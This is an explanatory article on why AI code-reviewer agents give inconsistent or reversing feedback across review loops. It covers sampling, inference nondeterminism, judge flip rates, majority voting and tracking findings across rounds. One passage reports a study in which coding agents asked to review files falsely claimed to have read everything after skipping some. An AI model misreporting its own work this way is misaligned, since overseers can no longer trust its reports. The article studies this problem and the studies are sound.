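# Why AI reviewer agents contradict themselves, and what this does to review loops

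## What reviewer agents do and two ways they contradict themselves

A reviewer agent is a language model instructed to criticise or approve a piece of work, usually work that another model produced. Software teams use reviewer agents mostly on code. One model, the author agent, writes a change to a program. The reviewer agent lists what is wrong with the change, the author agent revises it, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves or they reach some limit. This is a review loop, and each review, together with the revision that follows it, is a round. A review loop makes sense only if the reviewer's requests are roughly consistent from one round to the next, and they are not always consistent.

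In January 2026 a developer with the username makingstuffs described a reviewer contradicting itself in the Hacker News thread *Building a better Bugbot*. The reviewer, either Cursor's Bugbot or Anthropic's Claude, found a bug and recommended a fix that the developer thought reasonable. After the developer made the fix, the reviewer criticized it and recommended restoring the old code. The developer did so out of curiosity, and the reviewer repeated its original recommendation. The developer said this happened many times, and eventually switched off automatic reviews and ran them only on request.

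This is an anecdote, and the developer posted no code or logs. Other people in the thread had better experiences. One wrote that Bugbot finds real bugs that most human reviewers at their company miss, and asked why the flip-flopping should matter, since the reviewer's purpose is to flag a possible bug to a person who has to read the code anyway. That is a fair point when a person reads the review, but it is much weaker when the reader is another model that does whatever the review requests. A third commenter compared the situation to a linter (a program that checks code against fixed style rules) with one rule against tabs and another against spaces. An author agent that obeyed every request would convert the file back and forth until someone stopped it.

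### How a language model writes a review

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From all the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

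Suppose a review so far reads "The main problem with this function is", and the model gives a 45% probability to a continuation about error handling and 35% to one about naming. One run might criticize the error handling and the next the naming. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the two reviews then grow further apart, even though the code is the same. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program take the most likely token every time, but in practice this doesn't quite eliminate the variation. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which models still varied between identical runs at their most deterministic settings.

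An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model can output a tool call, which is a request to open a file, search the code or run a test. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Two reviews of the same work can therefore also differ because they may rest on different evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, ran the commercial agent Codex as a security reviewer twice on each of 13 code changes. Runs made between 12 and 47 tool calls and read between 5 and 23 files. On the same change, one run made up to 2.2 times as many tool calls as the other.

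The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A reviewer's second review can take account of its first only if the surrounding program puts the first review, or some record of it, into the input. Whether the program does this is a design choice. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's code reviewer used to treat each review as an isolated event but can now carry memory from one to another.

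### One round, step by step

Code usually reaches a reviewer as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a fixed version of a code base, with a title and a description. Someone has to accept, or "merge", the pull request before the changes take effect. For example, an author agent might open a pull request with code that calls an outside web service and retries whenever the service returns a "too many requests" error.

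The reviewer agent receives its instructions, the lines added and removed, and the change's title and description. If it has tools, it can also look at the surrounding code, and some set-ups supply test results or a written requirement. It returns a verdict, such as approve or reject, and a list of findings. A finding normally gives a place in the code, an explanation and a suggested change. In one finding shown by GitHub, which fits the example, the reviewer warns that the retry loop could run forever if the service refuses a request without giving a wait time, and suggests limiting the number of retries and lengthening the pause between them. Copilot averages about five comments per review and makes none in 29% of reviews.

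The author agent then receives the findings and edits the code, though some pipelines give this job to a separate model, called a fixer. The new version goes back to the reviewer for the next round. The loop ends when there are no blocking findings, which are those the author must resolve before the work can go through. If some remain after a maximum number of rounds, the loop ends anyway, and a person may take over. Many teams also use other checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated verification and AI review with human approval that depends on the risk of the change. Without such checks, only the reviewer's opinion or the round limit stops the loop.

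The idea goes back to Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a single model wrote an output, gave feedback on it and used the feedback to revise it, with no extra training. Current systems often use separate models as author and reviewer, but the cycle is the same.

### Inconsistency, reversal and plain disagreement

Run-to-run inconsistency means that the same reviewer returns different verdicts or findings on identical input. For example, a reviewer might report the endless loop in the retry code on the first run and only a badly named variable on the second, even though the code hasn't changed. A conventional security scanner gives the same list every time because it applies fixed rules. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) repeated identical scans of small JavaScript projects and found that language models' results varied between runs.

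Now suppose that the author agent adds the limit on retries, and in round two the reviewer asks for its removal because giving up would lose a customer's order. A request like this, which contradicts the reviewer's own earlier request, is a reversal. A different review is expected because the input has changed, but the contradiction is a problem. The second request may still be right, since the first may have been a mistake, and human reviewers also change their minds about a suggestion once they see it implemented. But either one of the requests was wrong or both options were acceptable, and in both cases the loop has wasted a round.

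In the Hacker News story, the reviewer reversed itself even though, as far as the account goes, it was consistent on identical input. Its first and third reviews dealt with the same code and made the same recommendation. The obvious test, running it several times on the original code and comparing the results, would not have revealed the problem.

In a working loop, it is harder to tell why a reviewer's feedback changed, because the input also changes every round. Suppose the reviewer complains in round three about lines that haven't changed since round one. The complaint isn't a reversal, because it contradicts no earlier request. The most likely explanation is run-to-run inconsistency, meaning the reviewer could have reported the problem in round one but happened not to. An edit elsewhere could also have created the problem. A team could find out by resubmitting the old version several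 times, but few teams have a reason to do that in the middle of a job.

Two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, may review the same change differently without either reviewer contradicting itself. Some products rely on such differences. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reports on a new Copilot tier that runs eight review agents on one change and combines their findings.

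However, some differences between reviewers can also appear between runs of a single reviewer. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of code review on real pull requests, found that different models had 36 correctly identified known problems in common, while five runs of one model had 27. The comparison is rough because each additional review can shrink the overlap but not enlarge it, and the models date from 2025. Still, it is a reason to run each reviewer more than once before attributing a disagreement to a difference between models.

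### Why a verdict can hold while the findings change

Many different lists of findings can lead to the same verdict. Suppose a change has ten problems, and a reviewer notices each one independently with probability 0.3 and rejects the change if it notices any. The chance of rejection is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so two reviews will nearly always agree that the change is not ready. Yet on average each review lists three problems, and the two lists share only 10 × 0.3², or about one.

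Real findings are not independent in this way, and some bugs are so obvious that the reviewer finds them every time. But under the same assumptions, once the author agent has fixed eight of the ten problems, the chance of rejection falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, even though the reviewer is just as likely as before to find each remaining problem. Verdicts that look reliable on bad work may therefore be much less reliable when the work is nearly finished and the loop has to decide whether to stop.

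Shergadwala measured the gap between answers and reasons directly, on text instead of code. Four AI judges repeatedly answered yes-or-no questions about whether two human-resources applications had followed their instructions, and justified each answer. The answers agreed in more than 99% of cases, but the justifications were far less stable. On tasks such as counting words, the most common justification accounted for as little as 19% of runs, partly because the measure treated counts of 155 and 156 words as different reasons even if both were under the limit. On questions of tone and style, which involve no numbers, the stability of justifications still ranged from 35% to 83%.

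In a review loop, a reviewer's reasons matter more than its verdict, because the author agent acts on the reasons. Chen and colleagues describe a pull request that let users of one project reach data belonging to another. A reviewer correctly blocked it, but the problem it reported was an unrelated one in how the software displayed secrets. An author agent that followed this review would have fixed the display and left the vulnerability in place. Chen and colleagues also compared their own reviewer, PRGuard, with the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit on twelve pull requests with real vulnerabilities. Each blocked ten, so they tied on verdicts, but PRGuard identified and substantiated the actual vulnerability in all ten of its blocks, and CodeRabbit in four. The comparison favored PRGuard, which had discovered these vulnerabilities in the first place.

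A reviewer can also report the same flaw in two runs but treat it as blocking in only one. When Chen and colleagues reran PRGuard on 44 vulnerable pull requests, with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, its verdict changed on eight of them, but whether it identified the vulnerability changed on only two. (A vulnerability that it missed both times counts as unchanged.)

Scores, which some loops use in place of approval, may depend even less on the findings. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Yet for two of the three models, the score fell by less than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Some of these reviews may have repeated a wrong number without objecting to it. Whether or not the reviewers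 objected, an author agent trying to raise its score would have had little reason to correct the numbers.

### How common the arrangement is

In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In a separate 2026 LeadDev report, based on a different question, 28% of respondents said they use AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before.

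The share is smaller still when measured by pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that coding agents leave. They identified 2,830,284 pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. The same product appeared as both author and reviewer in most of the reviewed pull requests (208,145). These same-product cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

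The survey and the count are compatible, because an organisation can rely on AI review and still apply it to only a fraction of its changes. The count also leaves out private code and any agent that left no signature. Neither measures how many loops there are, and the count treats a pull request with a single AI review the same as one that went through nine rounds. Automatic review, at least, now seems to be routine. GitHub reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request.

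Teams use AI review because agents write code faster than people can read it, but it is less clear that AI review helps people keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Only 14% said that their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, so the person who has to settle a reviewer's contradiction will often have no written rule to follow.

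## The view that the reviewer is a noisy instrument

The first explanation of inconsistent reviews is that an AI reviewer works much like a cheap kitchen scale, which may show 498, 503 and 500 grams for the same bag of flour. Each reading is the true weight plus a small random error, and a cook can average several readings or buy a better scale. On this view, the reviewer has a usual verdict on any given piece of work, single runs sometimes depart from it, and contradictions appear when a team treats one run as exact.

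If the reviewer is a noisy instrument, controlling the computation more tightly or combining several runs should reduce the variation, and the variation should be greatest on borderline work. These predictions have turned out to be at least partly true. The explanation is also easy to act on, because a team can buy more runs without knowing why the reviewer reaches one verdict rather than another.

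### Why output varies even at temperature zero

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program that runs the model normally picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random choice, but the output can still change because the model's token scores differ slightly from run to run.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the sum is rounded to 10^20. Subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

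A language model computes its scores by adding up long lists of numbers. The server splits each list into blocks, adds up each block and combines the results. To save time, it also processes many users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the server splits these sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the service is.

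Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), calls this the primary reason nearly all such services give varying output. Processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, which was an older explanation, but the lab pointed out that this order would matter in hardly any steps of the usual computation.

A change in the last digits of a token's score affects which token is chosen only when the top two are almost tied. But a review is long, and one changed token can change the rest of the text. If a near-tie led to a different choice at one token in 2,000, two runs of a 1,000-token review would differ about 39% of the time.

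Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by removing the suspected cause. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab first requested 1,000 outputs from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. It then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it comes from a single model, and the 80 texts may contain far fewer than 80 different answers.

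LMSYS has built on this work in SGLang, a program for serving language models. A team that runs its own model can use it, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider. Another cause may be the "mixture of experts" design of many large models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Scale AI, which builds and evaluates AI agents for businesses, argues that the other requests in a batch can affect this routing.

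Fixing the computation makes the model repeat one of its possible outputs, which need not be the best one. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested this with three open-weight models that labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. Switching off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with the average single run. This drop was no larger than the ordinary spread between runs, so the safer conclusion is that switching off sampling made the models repeatable without making them more accurate. The paper goes further and describes a trade-off between consistency and performance.

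### How often verdicts change

Rounding errors would do little harm if they changed only the wording of a review. To find out whether they also change the verdict, researchers give a model the same input many times. Most have tested judges, models that return only a verdict, often a choice between two answers to the same question.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) began with a pilot on 50 questions from Arena-Hard, a standard test set. Two Gemini models each answered every question once, and a third Gemini model chose the better answer to each question ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the questions. The flip rate, which Ayyagari defines as the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, averaged 6.4%.

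The full study compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed reference model. The same judge had a flip rate of 4.9% over 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.3% over 8,050 on a second test set. Other judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on the second set. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because the service could have returned some stored responses. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this, so the true rates may be higher.

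Most of this noise cancels out when the verdicts are used to rank models. With the Gemini judge, no model went from beating the reference to losing to it in any of the ten runs, and the top five were always the same five. This fits the idea of measurement noise, since random errors in hundreds of verdicts should largely cancel. The noisier Sonnet 4.5 judge, however, changed its top three in at least half of the pairs of runs. A review loop acts on each verdict as it comes instead of averaging over 500, so the flip rate matters more there than the stability of the ranking.

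Verdicts varied more in a test closer to everyday use. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict for the task. Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate, but Ayyagari defines the term differently. If one run in five departs from the most common verdict, the flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition and about 32% by Ayyagari's.

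At temperature zero, the flip rates by Yagubyan's definition fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. So sampling caused much of the variation, though not all of it. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so the input varied slightly between trials, and some of the flips may be reactions to the order.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found the least consistent judges. They ran each of three models three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, the best model scored 0.56 and gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. On the simpler question of whether a summary was consistent with its article, the same model scored 0.79. These were fairly small models from 2025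 or earlier, and current reviewers may well do better.

A more recent study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026), found a much steadier judge. It tested whether coding agents asked to review collections of files admitted skipping some of them. For each of 774 incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed to have read everything. Claude judged each case eight times on identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. If it had picked categories at random in the proportions it actually used, all eight would have agreed less than 1% of the time.

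This judge had an easier task than most reviewers. Its input included an automatically compiled record of which files the agent had opened, and it had to choose among three defined categories. It was also a much more capable model than the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge* or *Rating Roulette*. The result shows that verdicts can be highly repeatable when the question is narrow and the input contains the relevant facts. Nobody has separated the effects of the input, the categories and the model, so the result doesn't show that a strong model would be equally consistent on an open question such as "what is wrong with this code?"

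### Why close calls vary most

In these studies, most of the flips come from a minority of items. Ayyagari's main judge changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In Yagubyan's study, each judge departed from its usual verdict in more than 20% of trials on eight of the 29 tasks, but in only 4% or 6% of trials on the median task.

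A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that the reviewer's assessment of a piece of work is a score, that each run adds a small random error to it, and that the reviewer approves if the total is above zero. The error often changes the verdict when the score is close to zero, but almost never when it is far from zero. If a single run gives the usual verdict with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 0.99, 32% when p is 0.8 and 50% when p is 0.5.

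Ayyagari identifies close calls by their wavering verdicts, so that study alone can't show that close calls cause wavering. An ambiguous question could also make the verdict waver. Yagubyan has more independent evidence, because the judges also scored each answer separately out of 10. Many tasks with nearly equal scores had high flip rates. The scores were also noisy, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gap between two competing answers was less than 0.4 points, so scoring each answer only once could easily put the wrong one ahead.

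Another reason to expect unreliable verdicts late in a review loop is that the work is neither clearly bad nor clearly finished once the author agent has fixed the obvious problems.

Even a reviewer with a low error rate can be unreliable if it has to be right every time. A reviewer that is right 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets five in a row right only 77% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a language-model benchmark whose questions are meant to be easy for people, reports a similar gap in its human results. Four people answered each of its 136 original questions without calculators or AI. Their answers were right 90.8% of the time, but all four were right on only 63% of the questions.

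Small random errors could produce a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets five in a row right only 86% of the time. The drop is not purely noise, though, since each variant is a different input, and these questions are not reviews. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions correctly. A review loop of several rounds resembles the stricter test, because one wrong request can undo the work of an earlier round.

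### What voting can fix

If single runs are noisy, the natural remedy is to run the reviewer several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose that each run independently gives the usual verdict with probability 0.8. Two runs then disagree 32% of the time. A majority of five gives the usual verdict whenever at least three runs do, which has the probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

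Taking the majority vote of a panel of five raises the chance of the usual verdict from 80% to 94.2%. Two separate panels of five would still disagree about 11% of the time.

Majority voting can help more in a loop that stops at the first approval. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves a piece of work in one run out of five, and the author agent keeps resubmitting it with trivial changes. With one run per round, the work has a 67% chance of being approved within five rounds. With a majority vote of five runs, the chance falls to 26%, but this takes five times as many reviewer runs per round.

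Voting helps least where the variation is greatest. If a single run gives the usual verdict only 55% of the time, a majority of five gives it 59% of the time. This is why Yagubyan's judges needed 11 trials on average to match the majority verdict of all 50 trials in 95% of cases. One trial matched it in 86.6% of cases, and three trials in about 90%. On the 15 less stable tasks, even 90% took 15 trials.

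A team could save money by running the reviewer a few times and adding more runs only if the verdicts disagree. Yagubyan recommends something similar for benchmarks. In a review loop, it may make more sense to send a split vote to a person, because a narrow majority is weak evidence of whether the work is ready.

The more serious limit is that voting recovers the reviewer's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the reviewer approves a bad change 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes approves it 94.2% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports only small gains from voting on a test set designed to mislead judges. A small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

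This is because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. A judge that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong is perfectly consistent, but no number of votes will raise its accuracy above 60%. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between errors in repeated votes at 0.94 or more for the Qwen models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models, where 1 would mean that every vote fails on the same questions. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

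Voting sometimes improves accuracy. In *Rating Roulette*, a majority vote of three runs was between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the average single run. This modest but useful gain came from judges whose single runs often disagreed.

All these results concern verdicts, which are easy to count. A team that wants to vote on findings must first decide when two differently worded findings report the same problem. Voting may also discard a real problem that only one run noticed.

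### Moving decisions into fixed rules

Another way to reduce noise is to give the model fewer decisions to make. An ordinary coding agent decides which files in a pull request to examine and what to look for, and may decide differently next time. The code reviewer in *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fixed rules, based on each changed file's type and location, to determine whether to review the file and which checklist to apply. The checklist for a programming language might cover errors that arise when several processes run at once, while one for configuration files might cover the handling of passwords and keys.

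The system then starts a separate reviewer agent for each file. The agent has six tools, each with limits, instead of free use of the command line. For example, it can read no more than 500 lines of a file at a time. By default, it must stop after 30 steps. When the agent reports a problem, conventional code tries to find the right line by matching a quoted snippet, and calls the model only if this fails.

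In the last step, the model receives the changed lines and the proposed comments, but not the other material the reviewer agent collected. It removes comments that the changed lines directly contradict and keeps a comment if the evidence might be elsewhere in the code. It can't add new comments.

The choice of files and the criteria for reviewing them stay the same, but the findings can still vary because the model writes them. Fixed rules also have the same blind spots on every run. By default, the system leaves out generated code and the sample data that tests use, even when the bug is there.

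Li and colleagues tested OpenCodeReview on 200 real pull requests, for which experts had confirmed 1,505 valid comments. With Claude Opus 4.6, 33.9% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched a confirmed comment, compared with 7.2% for Anthropic's Claude Code, which used about 15 times as many tokens. But Claude Code found more of the confirmed problems, 28.9% against 20.0%. With all five models that Li and colleagues ran in both systems, OpenCodeReview made fewer unmatched comments but missed more of the confirmed problems. They tested OpenAI's Codex with one model, and with that model OpenCodeReview had a larger share of matching comments (32.1% against 27.8%) and found more of the confirmed problems (15.5% against 4.9%).

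A comment that matches nothing on the list may still be correct, so these figures probably understate the accuracy of every system. Fewer spurious findings would be an advantage in review loops, since an author agent may act on all of them. But the comparison doesn't measure consistency. Li and colleagues give run-to-run variation as a main reason for their design, yet they don't report how much OpenCodeReview's reviews of the same pull request vary. Fixing the choice of files should reduce this variation, but it is unclear by how much.

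### Why a noise-free reviewer could still reverse itself

If a team removes all the noise from a reviewer by setting the temperature to zero and making the arithmetic deterministic, identical input will always give an identical review. Reviews of even slightly different input may still be inconsistent, and the input differs in every round of a loop because the author agent has just changed the work.

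A deterministic reviewer could therefore ask for a limit on retries whenever the code has none, and ask to remove the limit whenever the code has one. The Hacker News story from the previous section looks more like this than like noise.

AI judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed, which is worrying. Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the order of the two answers being compared. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges in their study, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases, and the smallest Qwen model did so in 32%. They used a low but nonzero temperature, so some of these changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

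The order of the answers doesn't always matter this much. When Ayyagari reversed it in a second pilot, the same model won overall in every run. But one of the two models was clearly stronger, and order effects are most likely when the answers are close in quality.

The wording of the instructions can matter too. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing what they asked for, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 trials, so a single unlucky run can't explain the changes, though some of these cases may have been near-ties.

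Those who see the reviewer as a noisy instrument can reply that order and wording are just further sources of noise. The remedy is to show the answers in both orders, vary the instructions and combine the results. Scale AI, which does something like this, reports that its evaluation results used to shift by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, and that a panel of three judges with differently worded instructions cut the variance by at least half. The company gives few details, but the claim is plausible, since averaging three fully independent measurements would cut the variance by two-thirds.

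Averaging over an author agent's edits doesn't work. A team can average over the order of the answers because it knows the order shouldn't affect the verdict, but the edits are supposed to affect it. Averaging the reviews of the old and new versions would defeat the purpose of reviewing the new one.

Repeated runs can still help a team tell noise from a real reversal. Suppose the reviewer recommends a limit on retries in four of five runs on the first version, then recommends removing it in four of five runs on the revised version. Noise is then an unlikely explanation, and further runs would probably repeat the contradiction.

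## The view that the reviewer loses track of earlier rounds

When a contradiction persists across repeated runs, the cause may be that the surrounding program hasn't given the reviewer its earlier review. On this view, each of the two conflicting requests may be sensible on its own, but the reviewer never has both in its input.

In the retry example, the reviewer was right both to ask for a limit in round one and to object in round two that giving up would lose a customer's order. With both reviews in its input, the reviewer could ask for a change that meets both concerns, such as keeping the limit and saving failed orders for a later attempt. With only the current code, it may well suggest removing the limit, and the author agent would then change the code back to what it was before round one.

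This view could explain the Hacker News story. If it is right, reversals should become rarer when the reviewer receives its earlier reviews. Researchers have tested only parts of this prediction, mostly by measuring how well models keep track of problems that other people raised. Their results suggest that a reviewer can receive the whole history and still fail to use it.

### How a problem comes back or disappears

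Suppose first that the reviewer starts afresh each round and sees only the current code. It can then raise a problem again that the team has already settled outside the code. For example, the author agent might explain in round one that another component already limits the retries, and the reviewer might accept this. The code hasn't changed, so in round two the reviewer finds the limit missing and reports it again.

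An unfixed problem can also disappear from the reviews, because a fresh reviewer has to find it again. If the reviewer notices a bug in 60% of its reviews and the author agent fails to fix it, the next review has a 40% chance of missing it. A loop that stops when there are no blocking findings could then stop with the bug still in place.

Suppose the reviewer receives the earlier findings, the author's replies and the latest changes. For each old finding, it has to locate the relevant lines, which may have moved, and decide whether the edit solves the problem. A comment from round one may describe code that no longer exists, and if the reviewer treats it as a description of the current version, it will report a fixed problem as a new one. The reviewer can also lose track of an open problem if it accepts the author agent's "fixed" without checking, or if it concentrates on the newest changes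 and overlooks an old finding.

Supplying the history therefore replaces some errors with others. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well models can read a review history.

### How well models track problems across rounds

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, measured this with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks from public GitHub projects in five programming languages. Each task follows a pull request through two to ten rounds, averaging 3.8. The original authors and reviewers were human, and the researchers filtered out bot activity.

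In each round, the model receives the description of the pull request, any linked issues, the current changes and the discussion so far. It has to identify the defects and assign each one a state:

- New: a reviewer raised the defect for the first time in this round.
- Open: a reviewer raised it earlier, and the author hasn't resolved it.
- Resolved: the author has changed the code to deal with it, and the change has passed a check in this round.
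- Reopened: the author resolved it in an earlier round, but it has come back.

In the retry example, the missing limit is a new defect in round one. It is still open in round two if the author agent has only lengthened the pause between attempts, and it is resolved in round three once the agent adds a limit. If the reviewer then asks the author agent to remove the limit and it does, the defect has reopened.

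Zheng and colleagues produced the correct answers by having a language model go through each complete history three times, and kept only the tasks on which all three runs agreed. Experienced developers then checked them. This makes the answers more reliable, but it probably also removed some of the most confusing histories.

Detection was mediocre. Zheng and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's reports that match a known defect, and recall is the share of known defects that the model reports. Then

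F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are six known defects and a model makes five reports, three of which match, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average F1 of 0.551, and the worst, Qwen3 Max, had 0.357. The known defects are those that human reviewers raised, so a model got no credit for finding a real problem that the reviewers had missed.

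Zheng and colleagues then checked whether each model gave the right state for the defects it had correctly detected. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 79.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 71.2% and Qwen3 Max 44.3%. Since Haiku found about 63% of the defects, it both found a defect and got its state right only about half the time.

The wrong states are good evidence that the reviewer loses track of earlier rounds. In 38.3% of them, the model called a resolved defect new, and in another 22.1% it called an open defect new. So in about 60% of the errors, the model treated a defect from an earlier round as new, even though the discussion was in the input.

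Four programmers also sorted the detection errors by cause. In the largest group of false reports (32.5%), the model matched a defect to the wrong version of the code and reported a problem the author had already fixed, which Zheng and colleagues call temporal misalignment. The largest group of missed defects (25.1%) were ones the model stopped mentioning while they were still unresolved. In another 15.2%, the model mistook a partial fix for a complete one. Losing track of earlier rounds was a leading cause of error but not the main one overall. Most of the other errors, such as presenting an optional improvement as a defect or missing a change's effect on another file, could happen in a single round.

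If long histories are the problem, performance should fall as the rounds go on. It did for most models, though unevenly:

| Model | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.531 | 0.477 | 0.518 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.624 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.529 | 0.515 | 0.396 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.503 | 0.533 | 0.483 | 0.533 | 0.333 |

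The last columns deserve little weight. Fewer than one task in six went beyond five rounds, and four of the seven models had the same score of 0.333 in round ten, which suggests that very few tasks got that far. Pull requests that need nine rounds are also likely to be harder than those that need three, so the scores may have dropped because of difficulty rather than the length of the history.

The other models were Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Stronger models are now available and may track defects much better. A more basic limitation is that MCR-Bench measures how well a model tracks defects raised by human reviewers, not how often it reverses its own advice. All the models also received the history, so the benchmark can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

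### Keeping a written record

If models are poor at reconstructing the state of each finding from a long discussion, the obvious remedy is to keep a list of findings and their states outside the model and give the model that list each round. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the company's own system of this kind. Up to seven specialised reviewers examine a change, and a coordinating model merges their findings into one review. When the author uploads a new version, the coordinator receives the full text of its last review, its comments on particular lines, and whether each comment is resolved.

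The coordinator then follows fixed rules. It leaves out findings that the developer has fixed, and the software closes those discussions. It must repeat unfixed findings, even if they haven't changed, to keep their discussions open. If a person has marked a finding as resolved, the coordinator respects that unless the problem has become materially worse. It also treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix". If the developer writes "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either closes the discussion or argues back.

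These rules directly address two of the failures in MCR-Bench. An unfixed finding can't disappear if the coordinator follows the rule to repeat it, and the record includes decisions that exist only in the discussion. But the model still has to decide whether an edit fixes the problem, which is where partial fixes cause trouble.

The published rules also don't cover a new finding that contradicts an old one. The record might show that the author added a limit on retries at the reviewer's request, but the rules don't require the coordinator to check this before asking for the limit to be removed. A record would probably help more if it included the reason for each request, because the reviewer could then see what problem would return without the limit.

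Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's own review service, describes a different arrangement, in which teams can have the service review every new version and close the discussion of any problem the author has fixed. Replying to a finding has no effect on the reviewer, so an author who wants to act on one has to change the code.

Teams can also give the service written instructions about repeat reviews. In Anthropic's example, the reviewer is instructed to report only important problems after the first review, so that a small fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". This could prevent many late reversals on matters of taste. To follow the instruction, the reviewer only needs to know that an earlier review took place, without knowing its contents. The instruction wouldn't prevent the reversal in the retry example, because losing a customer's order is an important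 problem.

Tools without such provisions may do badly in later rounds. Zheng and colleagues also adapted PR-Agent, an open-source review tool designed for a single pass, and ran it on MCR-Bench. For five of the six models they tried, F1 was lower with PR-Agent than with a plain prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 0.310 with PR-Agent and 0.542 with the plain prompt. They suspect that PR-Agent loses some of the relevant history when it selects and processes its input, though they didn't test this separately.

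### Yielding to the author

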